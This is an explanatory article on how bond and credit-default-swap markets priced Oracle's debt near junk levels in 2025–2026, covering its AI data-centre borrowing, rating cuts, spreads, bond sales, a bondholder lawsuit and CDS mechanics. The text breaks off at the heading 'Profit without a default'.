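# How Bond Markets Priced Oracle's Debt Near Junk Levels in Mid-2026

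## Oracle's debt and how bond markets price credit risk

Oracle Corporation is an American technology company that began by selling database software and now also rents out computing power from very large data centres, much of it for artificial intelligence. In July 2026 its debt was still rated investment grade, the category for borrowers that credit-rating agencies consider unlikely to default. On 9 July S&P Global Ratings lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB-, one step above speculative grade, or junk (PPC Land, 2026). Investors were already demanding higher returns than borrowers with that rating usually pay. Oracle's ten-year bonds paid about 6.5% a year. The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* placed that return closer to the BB range of junk debt than to the average for BBB borrowers. Insurance against an Oracle default cost almost 2% of the insured sum per year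 on 17 July, the highest closing price on record according to a market note reproduced in *Oracle Is a Canary in the Coal Mine* (Kass, 2026).

### From software company to heavy borrower

Oracle borrowed heavily well before AI. When it sold bonds in 2014, it listed share buybacks, dividends and acquisitions among the likely uses of the money. Its long-term borrowings were between $72 billion and $86 billion at the end of each fiscal year from 2021 to 2025, according to balance-sheet data from edgar.tools. Lenders could be fairly relaxed about this because the old business needed little new investment. Companies that run Oracle software pay every year for support. That income was $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026, and had barely changed over three years, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

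Cloud contracts for AI require spending up front and bring in revenue years later. In September 2025 Oracle announced that it had signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers in one quarter. They helped raise its remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned, to $455 billion. To earn that money Oracle has to build or rent data centres and fill them with chips. The annual report that Oracle (2026) filed on 22 June shows how this spending affected its finances within a year.

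| $ billion | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 |
| Borrowings at year end | 92.6 | 129.5 |
| Remaining performance obligations at year end | 138 | 638 |

Free cash flow is the first line minus the second. Cash from operations rose by half from the year before, but capital expenditure still exceeded it by $23.7 billion. Oracle (2026) reported total revenue of $67.4 billion for the year in results published on 10 June, so the company spent more than 80 cents on buildings and equipment for every dollar of sales. It covered the gap by selling $43 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred shares that convert into common stock in 2029. It raised more than it needed that year, and its cash and marketable securities rose from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion. Part of the money it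 had borrowed was therefore still unspent at the end of May, held for the next round of construction.

Oracle's borrowings do not include its largest commitment, another $260 billion of leases that it had signed by the end of May, nearly all for data centres. These leases had not yet begun, so they did not appear on its balance sheet. Most start between the summer of 2026 and fiscal 2029 and run for fifteen to nineteen years. Adding the full $260 billion to Oracle's debt would overstate the burden because it is the total of future rent. Spread evenly over seventeen years, it comes to roughly $15 billion a year, which is still close to half of what operations generated in fiscal 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Oracle expects to sublet much of this space for shorter periods than it has leased it. If demand weakens, Oracle will still owe rent after those subleases end.

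Oracle has $638 billion of contracted revenue to weigh against all this, but lenders can't fully count on it because Oracle must deliver the capacity before it can bill for it, and the customers must be able to pay. S&P attributes about half of the total to a single customer, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Cape Fear Advisors found no such split in Oracle's filings or either company's own statements, so the share is an outside estimate, though a widely accepted one. Customers have taken on some of the risk by prepaying for hardware or supplying it themselves. Oracle put the value of that hardware at $75 billion.

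Analysts usually summarise a borrower's position with one ratio, leverage, which is debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). Ranganathan, in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, put Oracle's leverage at roughly 4.3 on its reported figures, against less than 1 for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those four are Oracle's main rivals as hyperscalers, companies that build and run very large data centres, and they entered the building boom with far more cash than Oracle.

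### Ratings and the line at BBB-

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. The three dominant agencies are S&P, Fitch and Moody's. S&P and Fitch use the same letters, from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to the C grades and D for default, with a plus or minus to mark finer steps. Moody's writes the grades from AAA to B as Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba and B, and uses the numbers 1 to 3 instead of a plus or minus. One step on either scale is called a notch.

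The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, or Baa3 at Moody's. Bonds rated BB+ (Ba1) or lower are junk, also called "high yield". The difference in default risk between BBB- and BB+ is a matter of degree, as with any other notch, but the line matters in practice because many pension funds, insurers and bond funds have rules that limit or forbid holdings below it. A company downgraded to junk, known as a fallen angel, therefore loses some of its lenders largely regardless of their own view of the company.

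Oracle's credit ratings have fallen far since April 2015, when the term sheet for a bond sale listed them as A1 from Moody's, AA- from S&P and A+ from Fitch. In July 2026, S&P cut its rating to BBB-, six notches below the 2015 level, citing the cost of the AI build-out. Moody's and Fitch rated Oracle one notch higher, at Baa2 and BBB respectively. Moody's had a negative outlook, which means a cut is possible over the next year or two.

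Traders reprice a company's bonds every day, whereas rating agencies change its credit rating only a few times a decade. Three linked numbers describe the traders' pricing.

### Price, yield and spread

A bond is a loan cut into tradable pieces. The borrower promises a fixed payment each year, called the coupon, and the return of the face value on a set date, so bondholders know their best possible outcome from the start. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, complained to Ranganathan that lenders to Oracle carry the downside of its bets without much of the upside. Lenders can respond to that risk by paying less for the bonds.

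A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at today's price if the borrower pays everything it owes and the buyer holds the bond until it matures. The spread is the part of the yield above what a US Treasury bond of similar maturity pays. Investors treat Treasuries as free of default risk, so the spread is the extra return they require for lending to a company. Investors measure spreads in basis points (bp), or hundredths of a percentage point. In September 2025, for example, Oracle sold notes due in 2030 at a spread of 75 bp. The matching Treasury yielded 3.714%, so the notes yielded 4.464% (Oracle, *Final Pricing Term Sheet*, 2025).

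Credit risk is harder to judge from the price of an older bond. The price of Oracle's 4.125% bond due in May 2045, for example, looks alarming. After the July downgrade, the trading platform BondbloX listed it at 67.9 cents on the dollar, down 0.7 points, so just before the downgrade a buyer paid about 68.6 cents for each dollar that Oracle must repay.

For every $100 of face value the bond pays $4.125 a year, in two instalments of $2.0625, and then $100 in May 2045. On a purchase price of $68.60 the coupons alone are worth 6.0% a year. The buyer also gains $31.40 when Oracle repays the loan, but has to wait almost nineteen years for it. The yield is the single discount rate, *y*, that makes all the promised payments together worth today's price:

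Price = 2.0625 × [1 − (1 + *y*/2)^−*n*] ÷ (*y*/2) + 100 × (1 + *y*/2)^−*n*

Here *n* is the number of half-years left, about 37.7 in early July 2026. At a yield of 7.2%, the first term (the coupons) is $42.20 and the second (the final repayment) is $26.40, for a total price of $68.60. A higher *y* shrinks both terms, which is why a bond's price falls when its yield rises. For this bond, each extra tenth of a percentage point of yield takes about $0.80 off the price.

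Most of the discount at 68.6 cents comes from the rise in interest rates since the bond was issued, not from lenders expecting to lose a third of their money. Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2015) shows that the bond was sold at 99.589 cents, when the 30-year Treasury yielded 2.699%, with a spread of 145 bp. By the week of 13 July 2026, the 30-year Treasury yielded 5.06%, according to a market commentary from Rutgers. Investors will not pay full price for a 4.125% coupon when US government bonds yield about 5%. The 2045 bond is now closer to a 20-year loan, but Convex Trade's *20Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026) and *30Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026) show that the two Treasury yields were only 0.01 percentage points apart in mid-June.

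Running the formula at three different yields separates the causes.

| The same payments, priced as | Yield | Price (cents) | Further discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| a US Treasury bond in July 2026 | 5.06% | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| an Oracle bond at its 2015 spread of 145 bp | 6.51% | 74.3 | 14.4 |
| an Oracle bond at its actual July 2026 yield | 7.2% | 68.6 | 5.7 |

A Treasury bond with the same coupon would also have lost the first 11.3 cents, over a third of the discount, so that part is not specific to Oracle. The next 14.4 cents come from a spread that investors charged even when S&P rated the company AA-. Only the last 5.7 cents, less than a fifth of the discount, reflect a harsher view of Oracle than buyers took in 2015.

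That last figure is probably a little low. A shorter loan normally carries a smaller spread, and on the same day in 2015 Oracle sold 20-year notes at 125 bp. If the spread had stayed at 125 bp, the bond's price would be 76.1 cents, and the wider spread would account for 7.5 cents of the fall. The broad conclusion is the same with either starting spread. If Treasury yields had stayed at 2.7%, the bond would have been worth about 91 cents at the July 2026 spread.

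That spread was 7.2% minus 5.06%, or roughly 214 bp. It measures credit risk better than the yield or the price does, because it removes the effects of general interest rates and an old coupon. In February 2026 Oracle sold another bond with almost the same life, due in February 2046, but had to offer a coupon of 6.55%. At a yield of 7.2%, that bond would cost about 93 cents on the dollar, 24 cents more than the older bond, even though the borrower is the same and the maturity is almost the same.

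Press reports do not always make the distinction. In November 2025, Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) cited a $3.5 billion Oracle bond trading at 65 cents as a sign of unease. Oracle has two long bonds of that size, and the price fits only the one from 2020, which has a 3.85% coupon. Most of that bond's discount also came from interest rates. The 8% fall since October, which Axios also cited, is better evidence. Comparisons of raw yields can also mislead. Ranganathan compared yields of 7% to 8% on Oracle's bonds with 2.5% to 3.5% on Alphabet's and Amazon's. The lower range cannot describe dollar bonds of similar length, since the US government was paying about 4.5% to borrow for ten years.

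According to Oracle's annual report, its bonds and other long-term borrowings had a face value of $128.1 billion and a market value of $114.4 billion at the end of May 2026, or 89 cents on the dollar. The figure was already 90 cents a year earlier, before Oracle began borrowing heavily for AI and before investors began to worry about data centres. The one-cent drop understates the older bonds' losses, because $43 billion of new bonds with higher coupons raised the average.

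A spread compensates investors for the losses they expect from default, for the uncertainty about those losses, and for holding a bond that is harder to sell quickly than a Treasury. Estimating how much of Oracle's spread reflects default alone requires a separate calculation.

### Credit default swaps

A credit default swap (CDS) puts a price on default risk without anyone having to buy a bond. The protection buyer makes regular payments to the seller. If the borrower goes bankrupt or fails to pay its debts during the life of the contract, the seller covers the loss on the insured amount. If neither happens, the seller keeps the payments. A downgrade, even to junk, does not trigger a payout.

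Traders express the price as a yearly percentage of the sum insured, and five years is the standard term. In December 2025, Treasury & Risk (2025) reported a price for Oracle of around 1.41% a year, or 141 basis points (bp). At 200 bp, close to the level of mid-July 2026, a buyer who insures $10 million of Oracle debt pays $200,000 a year, usually in quarterly instalments of about $50,000. Over five years without a default, that adds up to $1 million. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds were then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the conventional assumption, the seller would owe $6 million and the buyer's payments would stop.

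In practice, the standard American contract fixes the yearly payment at 100 or 500 bp, and the two sides settle the difference in cash upfront. A buyer of Oracle protection at 200 bp would typically pay $100,000 a year plus a little over $400,000 upfront. This is equivalent to paying 200 bp a year, and people still quote the spread that way.

Unlike ordinary insurance, a CDS on Oracle does not require the buyer to own any of the debt it covers. Investors can therefore use one to hedge other risks or to bet that Oracle's credit will worsen.

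CDS prices and bond spreads should stay close together. An investor who holds a five-year Oracle bond and buys five-year protection on it has passed the default risk to someone else, and should earn about the return on a Treasury. If the bond paid a spread of 250 bp and protection cost 150 bp, the investor would earn the extra 100 bp at little risk, and others would copy the trade until the gap narrowed. Some gap remains because real trades cost money to finance and can be hard to exit. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) measured the gap for five-year contracts. Oracle's CDS price ranged from 50 bp below its bond spread to 18 bp above it, and the gap varied about twice as much as Meta's.

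Differences in maturity create a wider gap. *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook* (Mutua, 2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 five-year CDS protection on Oracle cost about 156 bp, while its bonds due in 2041 and 2052 traded at spreads of 200 and 209 bp. These figures are consistent because the CDS covered Oracle only until 2031, while the bonds exposed their owners to its credit risk for fifteen to twenty-six years. A figure for Oracle's "credit spread" therefore means little without the instrument and the term.

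### Bond indexes

To judge whether 200 bp is a lot, investors use bond indexes to compare it with what other borrowers pay. An index is a list of bonds that meet published rules, with each bond weighted by size. The publisher calculates an average yield and spread for the whole list and for parts of it, such as all BBB or all BB bonds. Fund managers measure their results against these averages, and index funds buy the bonds on the list.

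Bloomberg publishes the main index of US investment-grade corporate debt. Mutua put the amount of Oracle debt in it at about $117 billion in June, some $13 billion less than the company's total debt. The two figures differ because the index includes only fixed-rate bonds with at least a year to maturity. Oracle owed $130.1 billion in face value at the end of May. Subtracting a $5.1 billion bank loan, $1.5 billion of short-term commercial paper, $1 billion of floating-rate notes and $5.25 billion of bonds due within a year leaves about $117 billion.

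Accounts of Oracle's rank differ. BondbloX called it the largest non-bank issuer in the index in December 2025, when it had $95 billion of bonds outstanding, and Mutua still ranked it as the largest outside the financial sector on 11 June 2026. By the time of the July downgrade, The Next Web placed it second among non-financial companies, behind Amazon. The June and July reports both excluded financial companies and gave the same figure for Oracle, $117 billion, so Amazon, which was also borrowing for data centres, probably overtook it in the weeks between.

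Whether it ranked first or second, Oracle was hard for bond investors to avoid. Bond indexes weight companies by how much they owe, so every large bond sale raised Oracle's share, and funds that tracked the index had to lend the company more.

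## How Oracle's bond spreads widened before the July 2026 downgrade

Index funds had little choice about lending to Oracle, but other investors demanded a higher return for doing so in the ten months before the downgrade. Spreads widened from September 2025 to the end of January 2026, then narrowed in February, when Oracle said how much it would borrow that year. By early June they had widened again, to at least their levels during a December sell-off.

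### The September 2025 sale

Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in six parts on 24 September 2025. Orders peaked at nearly $88 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2025), which let the banks running the sale cut the spreads they had first offered. The spread on the 40-year bond, which had a 6.1% coupon, fell from about 165 bp to 137 bp. The ten-year notes, which had a 5.2% coupon, were sold at a spread of 105 bp, according to 余 of the Taiwanese financial site cnyes.

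Buyers had reason to expect more borrowing. On the day of the sale, the research firm CreditSights estimated that Oracle would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028, and analysts expected its free cash flow to stay negative until 2029. But Oracle's signed contracts reassured buyers. Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Treasury & Risk that Oracle was building for customers it already had. "They've already come, contracts are in place," he said.

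Within weeks, news emerged that banks were arranging another $38 billion of loans for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin. The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026) describes the loans as finance for sites that a developer, Vantage Data Centers, would build with Oracle as the intended tenant. Press reports often added the $38 billion to Oracle's debts, although Oracle would owe rent rather than the loans themselves. It would pay that rent from the same cash as its bond interest.

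The first reaction was mild. *Oracle bonds sell off as AI investment fuels investor concerns*, a mid-November Reuters story republished by LexisNexis, reports that the yield on Oracle's 4.9% notes due 2033 rose just over 3 basis points in two weeks. Tim Horan of the wealth manager Chilton Trust called the episode "a bump in the road".

The slower widening over the autumn mattered more. Bank of America calculated that Oracle's spreads widened by 48 bp between 1 September and 14 November, compared with 15 bp for Meta (Fortune, 2025). The bank blamed a "deluge of supply". The five largest AI hyperscalers had issued $121 billion of debt, more than four times their yearly average over the previous five years. But supply can't be the whole explanation, because Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October, more than Oracle's $18 billion, and its spread widened by less than a third as much.

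### The December sell-off

On 10 December Oracle published quarterly results and raised its forecast for capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 by $15 billion, to about $50 billion. The next day the spread on its 6% bond due 2055 widened by 20 basis points to 196. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, had tried to reassure lenders by saying that the company would keep its investment-grade rating and would probably borrow less than analysts projected.

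On Friday 12 December, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. The spread on the 5.2% notes due 2035 widened by another 17 bp to 171 bp, according to 余. Oracle denied any delay to the sites it needed to fulfil its contracts and said all milestones were on track. The 5.95% bond due 2055, which had a spread of about 120 bp in September, widened by 20 bp that day to 211 bp. Wirz (2025), in *Bond Markets Flash Warning About AI Bubble Risk*, attributed this to the higher spending and did not mention the delays. Either would worry a lender, since higher spending means more debt and delays postpone revenue.

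Bloomberg's *Oracle Bonds Trade Like Junk as Spreads Widen, Debt Risk Flares* (2025) reported that investors who had bought the September bonds had paper losses of about $1.35 billion. The bonds' market value had fallen by that much, but an investor who holds a bond until Oracle repays it never takes the loss. Bloomberg compared the bonds to junk because the 2035 notes yielded 5.9%, more than the 5.69% average for the highest tier of junk bonds.

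The $1.35 billion loss was 7.5% of the $18 billion, and almost none of it came from interest rates, unlike the discount on Oracle's old 2045 bond. The 2035 notes sold close to face value in September, so they yielded about 5.2%. Their spread was 1.05 percentage points, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.15%. In December they yielded 5.9% with a spread of 1.71 points, which implies a Treasury yield of 4.19%. Treasury yields had hardly moved, and buyers had lost money because they had accepted too small a spread.

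BondbloX, also citing Bloomberg, gave a higher spread of 187 bp for the 2035 notes in the same days. The 171 bp figure is safer because it has an exact date and comes from Trace, the system that records US corporate bond trades.

Erica Spear, a credit analyst at JPMorgan, thought the pressure on Oracle's bonds would last into the new year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle a ‘Show Me Story’ on Big AI Debt Bet, JPMorgan Says* (2025). By the end of January, Oracle's ten-year bonds traded at a spread of around 175 bp, a little wider than on 12 December.

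### The bondholders' lawsuit

On 14 January 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, which had bought some of the September bonds, filed a proposed class action against Oracle in a New York state court in Manhattan on behalf of all the buyers. Oracle had said in the offering documents that it "may" need to borrow more. The bondholders argue that this wording was false and misleading because Oracle was already planning to do so. As evidence they cite the $38 billion of data-centre loans that followed seven weeks after the bond sale.

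The defendants include Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz and 16 banks that underwrote the sale. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the bondholders consider all of them strictly liable under the Securities Act of 1933. Under strict liability, bondholders would not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Oracle declined to comment.

The CreditSights estimate shows that Oracle's need for money was already known in September. That weakens any suggestion that the loans were unexpected, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because an outside analyst's forecast is a guess about what a company will do, while the offering documents are the company's own account of what it has already decided. On 2 December 2026 a New York judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge found it plausible that Oracle had misled investors about its overall credit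 position, according to *甲骨文误导债持人隐瞒OpenAI依赖 法官拒驳回* (2026) from 中财网, a Chinese financial news site. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide who is right.

The lawsuit itself probably had little effect on spreads. According to Treasury & Risk (2026), paper losses on the September bonds were just over $1.1 billion the morning after the filing, less than in mid-December.

### The $25 billion sale of February 2026

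On Sunday 1 February, Oracle said it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year. About half would come from selling convertible preferred shares and up to $20 billion of ordinary shares, the latter sold gradually on the stock exchange through an at-the-market programme. The other half would come from "a single, one-time issuance" of bonds (Oracle, 2026), and Oracle expected to issue no more bonds that year.

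Oracle sold those bonds the next day. They came in eight parts, and orders peaked at $129.45 billion, a record for a US investment-grade sale. Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* gives the details for each maturity, which are listed below except for $500 million of three-year floating-rate notes.

| Coupon and maturity | Amount sold ($bn) | Spread first offered (bp) | Final spread (bp) | Yield | Peak orders ($bn) | Final orders ($bn) |
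|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.55% 2029 | 3.0 | 125 | 95 | 4.60% | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| 4.95% 2031 | 3.5 | 145 | 115 | 4.99% | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| 5.35% 2033 | 3.0 | 160 | 130 | 5.35% | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| 5.70% 2036 | 5.0 | 175 | 145 | 5.73% | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| 6.55% 2046 | 2.25 | 200 | 170 | 6.56% | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| 6.70% 2056 | 5.0 | 210 | 180 | 6.71% | 24.2 | 20.5 |
| 6.85% 2066 | 2.75 | 225 | 195 | 6.86% | 17.4 | 12.8 |

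The banks cut every fixed-rate spread by 30 bp during the day, and some investors withdrew their orders in response. The three-year notes lost almost no orders. The 20-year bond lost nearly a third and the 40-year more than a quarter, so investors were less willing to accept the lower spreads on bonds that exposed them to Oracle for longer.

Large order books overstate demand in any bond sale, because investors ask for more than they expect to receive. Oracle's September sale had attracted orders for nearly five times the amount available, yet its buyers had losses within weeks. The price is better evidence of demand. Borrowers normally pay a few basis points (bp) more on new bonds than their existing bonds yield in the market, but Oracle paid about 1 bp less. Its new ten-year notes still cost it 40 bp more than those it had sold in September, or $20 million a year in extra interest on $5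 billion.

Oracle's existing bonds had already rallied by about 30 bp after the announcement, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand*. A company's bonds do not usually gain when it announces a very large sale of new ones. On the day of the sale, the 5.2% notes due 2035 traded at a spread of 140 bp and the 5.95% bond due 2055 at 178 bp.

### Why a funding plan moved the price

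Part of the answer is that Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in 2026, when some investors, The Star reported, had expected $40 billion to $60 billion. Expected sales lower the price of existing bonds long before they take place. An investor who thinks Oracle will soon offer ten-year notes at 145 bp will not buy its existing ones at 105 bp, so the spread on the existing notes has to widen until waiting offers no advantage. Once Oracle said it would sell no more bonds that year, investors had less reason to wait.

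The equity helped because Oracle never has to repay it, and shareholders absorb the losses first if the data centres disappoint. Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley, told clients that Oracle was selling shares earlier than they had expected. They had assumed it would wait until a fall to junk became a serious danger. They still advised caution for the longer term, according to The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026), because the sale was one step in a multi-year construction programme.

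TwentyFour Asset Management argued that the earlier widening reflected the supply of Oracle's bonds, not its ability to pay its debts. The rally fits that argument but can't prove it, because Oracle announced fewer bonds and more equity in the same press release. The two explanations also overlap, since each extra bond adds to both supply and Oracle's debt. Meta's bonds offer a rough check, because fewer Oracle bonds leave investors with more money for similar borrowers, while Oracle's new equity doesn't improve Meta's finances. Meta's spreads narrowed by about 3 bp that Monday, according to Bank of America research quoted by Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026) in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*. Most of Oracle's 30 bp narrowing was therefore specific to Oracle, whether it came from the company's bond supply or its finances.

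Supply matters more for a company of Oracle's size because funds limit how much of one borrower's debt they may hold. For example, a $10 billion fund that caps any single company at 2% could hold at most $200 million of Oracle debt. Oracle's index debt rose from $95 billion in January to $117 billion in June, or from about 1.2% to about 1.5% of a US investment-grade market worth roughly $8 trillion. A manager who copied the index would have gone from about $120 million of Oracle debt to about $150 million, still under the cap, but one who liked Oracle and already held $200 million could not have bought more at any spread. The investors most willing to lend reach their limits first, so each new sale depends more on investors who like the company less and want a higher return. Purchases by index funds reduce this effect.

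The spread also depends on how long the loan lasts. In February investors accepted 95 bp to lend to Oracle for three years but wanted 195 bp for forty years. A longer loan leaves more time for something to go wrong, and nobody can forecast how much a data centre will be used decades from now. Mike Contopoulos of the investment firm Richard Bernstein Advisors warned in December that more efficient chips could leave many data centres idle. Some of the bonds Oracle sold to pay for its build-out mature in 2065 and 2066.

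Long bonds also lose more value when spreads widen by the same amount. If spreads widen by 30 bp, the three-year notes from February lose about 80 cents per $100 of face value and the 40-year bond loses about $4. In the December sell-off, the September notes due 2035 fell to 96.32 cents on the dollar while the bond due 2065 fell below 90, according to 9fin, a financial data and news service. Investors who want protection against another such fall demand a higher spread on the long bonds from the start.

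### Wider again by June

Oracle kept its February promise through the spring and sold no more bonds of its own. The promise did not cover debt that financed data centres built for Oracle, and that borrowing continued. In April a $14 billion note tied to a large Oracle site in Michigan came to market, and its spread widened slightly at the end of the month as worries about OpenAI affected data-centre debt, Treasury & Risk (2026) reported.

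By 10 June, Oracle's 6.9% bond due 2052 traded at a spread of 221 bp and its 3.65% bond due 2041 at 215 bp. Investors had watched different bonds in the winter, so the comparison is rough. The 2052 bond had about four years less to run than the 30-year bond that Oracle sold at 180 bp in February, so its spread should have been slightly lower. It was also above the 2055 bond's 211 bp on 12 December, which suggests that the February rally had disappeared completely, at least for long maturities.

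That evening Oracle published its results for fiscal 2026 and a funding plan for fiscal 2027. It expected to raise about $40 billion from debt and equity, including the $20 billion at-the-market share programme it had announced in February. It said it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, so any new bonds in the fiscal year would be sold between January and May 2027.

On 11 June, Mutua reported, the spread on Oracle's 2041 bond narrowed by 15 basis points (bp) to 200 bp, and the spread on its 2052 bond narrowed by 12 bp to 209 bp. Oracle's shares fell by as much as 13%. The company had spent $5.7 billion more than it projected on capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, and it expected net capital expenditure of around $70 billion in fiscal 2027.

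Oracle's plan affected bondholders and shareholders differently because bondholders are paid first. Bondholders receive fixed payments, so they mainly care about how much more Oracle will borrow and how much equity would absorb losses before they do. The plan was good news on both counts. Shareholders own whatever remains after lenders are paid. For them, $70 billion of spending means a longer wait for free cash flow and more doubt about the eventual profit, and selling $20 billion of new shares divides that profit among more owners.

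Lenders also worried less because some customers prepaid or supplied their own hardware. John Lloyd, a credit portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, said these arrangements reduced the amount Oracle would have to borrow soon. Lenders' and shareholders' interests still partly overlap, because when the share price falls, Oracle has to sell more shares to raise the same $20 billion, and a deep enough fall could make borrowing look like the easier choice.

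A similar split had appeared in February, when the shares closed 2.7% lower on the day of the record bond sale, though the cause was less clear then. Lichtenberg and Roytburg note that the shares had been up about 2% until Oracle posted a message online insisting that a deal between Nvidia and OpenAI had "zero impact" on its own relationship with OpenAI. The message drew attention to Oracle's dependence on OpenAI, and the shares lost their gain.

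Oracle's bonds rallied in June on its promise that it expected to issue no more bonds in 2026, which was odd because it had said so in February and again in March. The new information was the total funding planned for the coming fiscal year, which left at most about $20 billion for borrowing if Oracle sold all the planned shares. Investors may also have doubted the earlier promise once spending exceeded the forecast. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, told Mutua that ambiguity widens spreads.

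In both plans Oracle stated only an expectation, not a commitment, and that expectation did not hold. On 2 November 2026 the company disclosed that it had priced another $10 billion of notes, with maturities from 2029 to 2046 and coupons from 7% to 8.65%, according to 金融界's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价 票面利率7.000%至8.650%* (2026), another Chinese financial news report. In February it had paid 4.55% on its notes due 2029 and 6.55% on its bonds due 2046. Coupons also reflect Treasury yields, so credit risk may not explain the whole increase.

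### The last levels before 9 July

The older 4.125% bond due 2045 is the best guide to spreads in the four weeks between the June rally and the downgrade. Its spread was roughly 214 bp just before S&P acted, when BondbloX described Oracle's dollar bonds as stable even though the price of default insurance had reached a record. The bond matures between the two that Mutua quoted at 200 and 209 bp on 11 June, so spreads had probably widened by about 10 bp since then. The 214 bp estimate uses a Treasury yield from the following week and could be off by a few basis points either way.

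The three bonds from the September sale allow the clearest comparison over time because the table below includes each at more than one date.

| Date | Bond | Spread (bp) | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 5.2% 2035 | 105 | First sold | 余 |
| 24 September 2025 | 5.95% 2055 | about 120 | First sold | Wirz |
| 24 September 2025 | 6.1% 2065 | 137 | First sold | Treasury & Risk |
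| 11 December 2025 | 6% 2055 | 196 | After a higher spending forecast | Treasury & Risk |
| 12 December 2025 | 5.2% 2035 | 171 | Reports of data-centre delays | 余 |
| 12 December 2025 | 5.95% 2055 | 211 | Reports of data-centre delays | Wirz |
| End of January 2026 | Ten-year bonds | about 175 | Before the 2026 funding plan | TwentyFour Asset Management |
| 2 February 2026 | 5.2% 2035 | 140 | Day of the $25 billion sale | Informa Connect |
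| 2 February 2026 | 5.95% 2055 | 178 | Day of the $25 billion sale | Informa Connect |
| 2 February 2026 | 6.1% 2065 | 192 | Day of the $25 billion sale | Informa Connect |
| 10 June 2026 | 3.65% 2041 | 215 | Before the fiscal 2027 funding plan | Mutua |
| 10 June 2026 | 6.9% 2052 | 221 | Before the fiscal 2027 funding plan | Mutua |
| 11 June 2026 | 3.65% 2041 | 200 | After the plan | Mutua |
| 11 June 2026 | 6.9% 2052 | 209 | After the plan | Mutua |
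| Just before 9 July 2026 | 4.125% 2045 | about 214 | Before the downgrade | Calculated from the yield in BondbloX |

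## How credit default swaps on Oracle became a hedge against AI spending

The price of credit default swaps (CDS) on Oracle, which insure against default, rose even faster than the company's bond spreads. Five-year protection cost less than 50 basis points (bp) a year in mid-2025. On 27 March 2026, more than three months before the downgrade, it closed at a record 198.18 bp. Yet Treasury & Risk's *Boom in Oracle CDS Market Shows Investors Want Hedge Against AI Crash* (2025) reported that few people expected Oracle to default soon. Many buyers wanted something that would gain value if confidence in AI collapsed, and Oracle CDS suited them because holders can make money long before any bond goes unpaid.

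### A trade from start to finish

Suppose a hedge fund bought protection on $10 million of Oracle debt on 19 November 2025, when the price reached 111 bp. The fund would have asked a dealer, usually a large bank, for a quote, and the two would have agreed on the amount and maturity. Oracle would not have been a party to the trade.

The fund would not have paid 111 bp a year, because investment-grade contracts carry a fixed coupon of 100 bp under reforms from 2009 that GlobalCapital's *CDS Big Bang Adhering Parties Top 2,000* describes. It would have paid 1% a year, plus a sum at the start to cover the missing 11 bp. S&P Global's *CDS Indices Primer* (2025) explains how traders work out that sum. From the buyer's side it is:

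Upfront payment ≈ (quoted spread − fixed coupon) × risky annuity × amount insured

The risky annuity is today's value of receiving $1 a year until the contract ends or the borrower defaults. Over five years it is worth less than $5, because money received later is worth less today and a default would end the payments. With interest rates around 3.5% and a spread of 111 bp, it is about 4.4. The fund would have paid 0.11% × 4.4 × $10 million, or about $48,000. When the spread is below 100 bp, as Oracle's was in mid-2025, the seller pays the buyer instead, because the fixed coupon is more than the protection is worth.

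According to *Credit Derivatives*, a guide by the law firm Kramer Levin, the 2009 reforms also removed debt restructuring from the events that trigger a payout on a US company, leaving bankruptcy and failure to pay. If Oracle persuaded its creditors to accept lower interest or later repayment, without missing a payment or filing for bankruptcy, protection buyers would receive nothing.

A committee of dealers and investors decides whether a default has occurred, and its rulings bind both sides of the swap. The *Big Bang Protocol* (2009), from ISDA, the trade association that writes the standard contracts, gave the committee this power.

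An auction then sets the payout. The *Credit Event Auction Primer* (2010), by Markit and Creditex, which ran the auctions, describes two rounds. Dealers first quote prices for the defaulted bonds, and the administrators average the best quotes to get a starting price. Protection buyers who own bonds can ask to sell them in the auction, and protection sellers can ask to buy. Most of these requests cancel out. In the second round, investors bid for the remainder, and the last bid needed to clear it becomes the final price, within limits that stop anyone from moving it far from the starting price.

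In the primer's invented example, $12 million of bonds is left for sale and the final price is 55.75 cents on the dollar. A fund with $10 million of protection would receive the remaining 44.25 cents on the dollar, or $4.425 million. The actual recovery rate isn't known until the auction, and it may be far from the 40% usually assumed.

### Profit without a default

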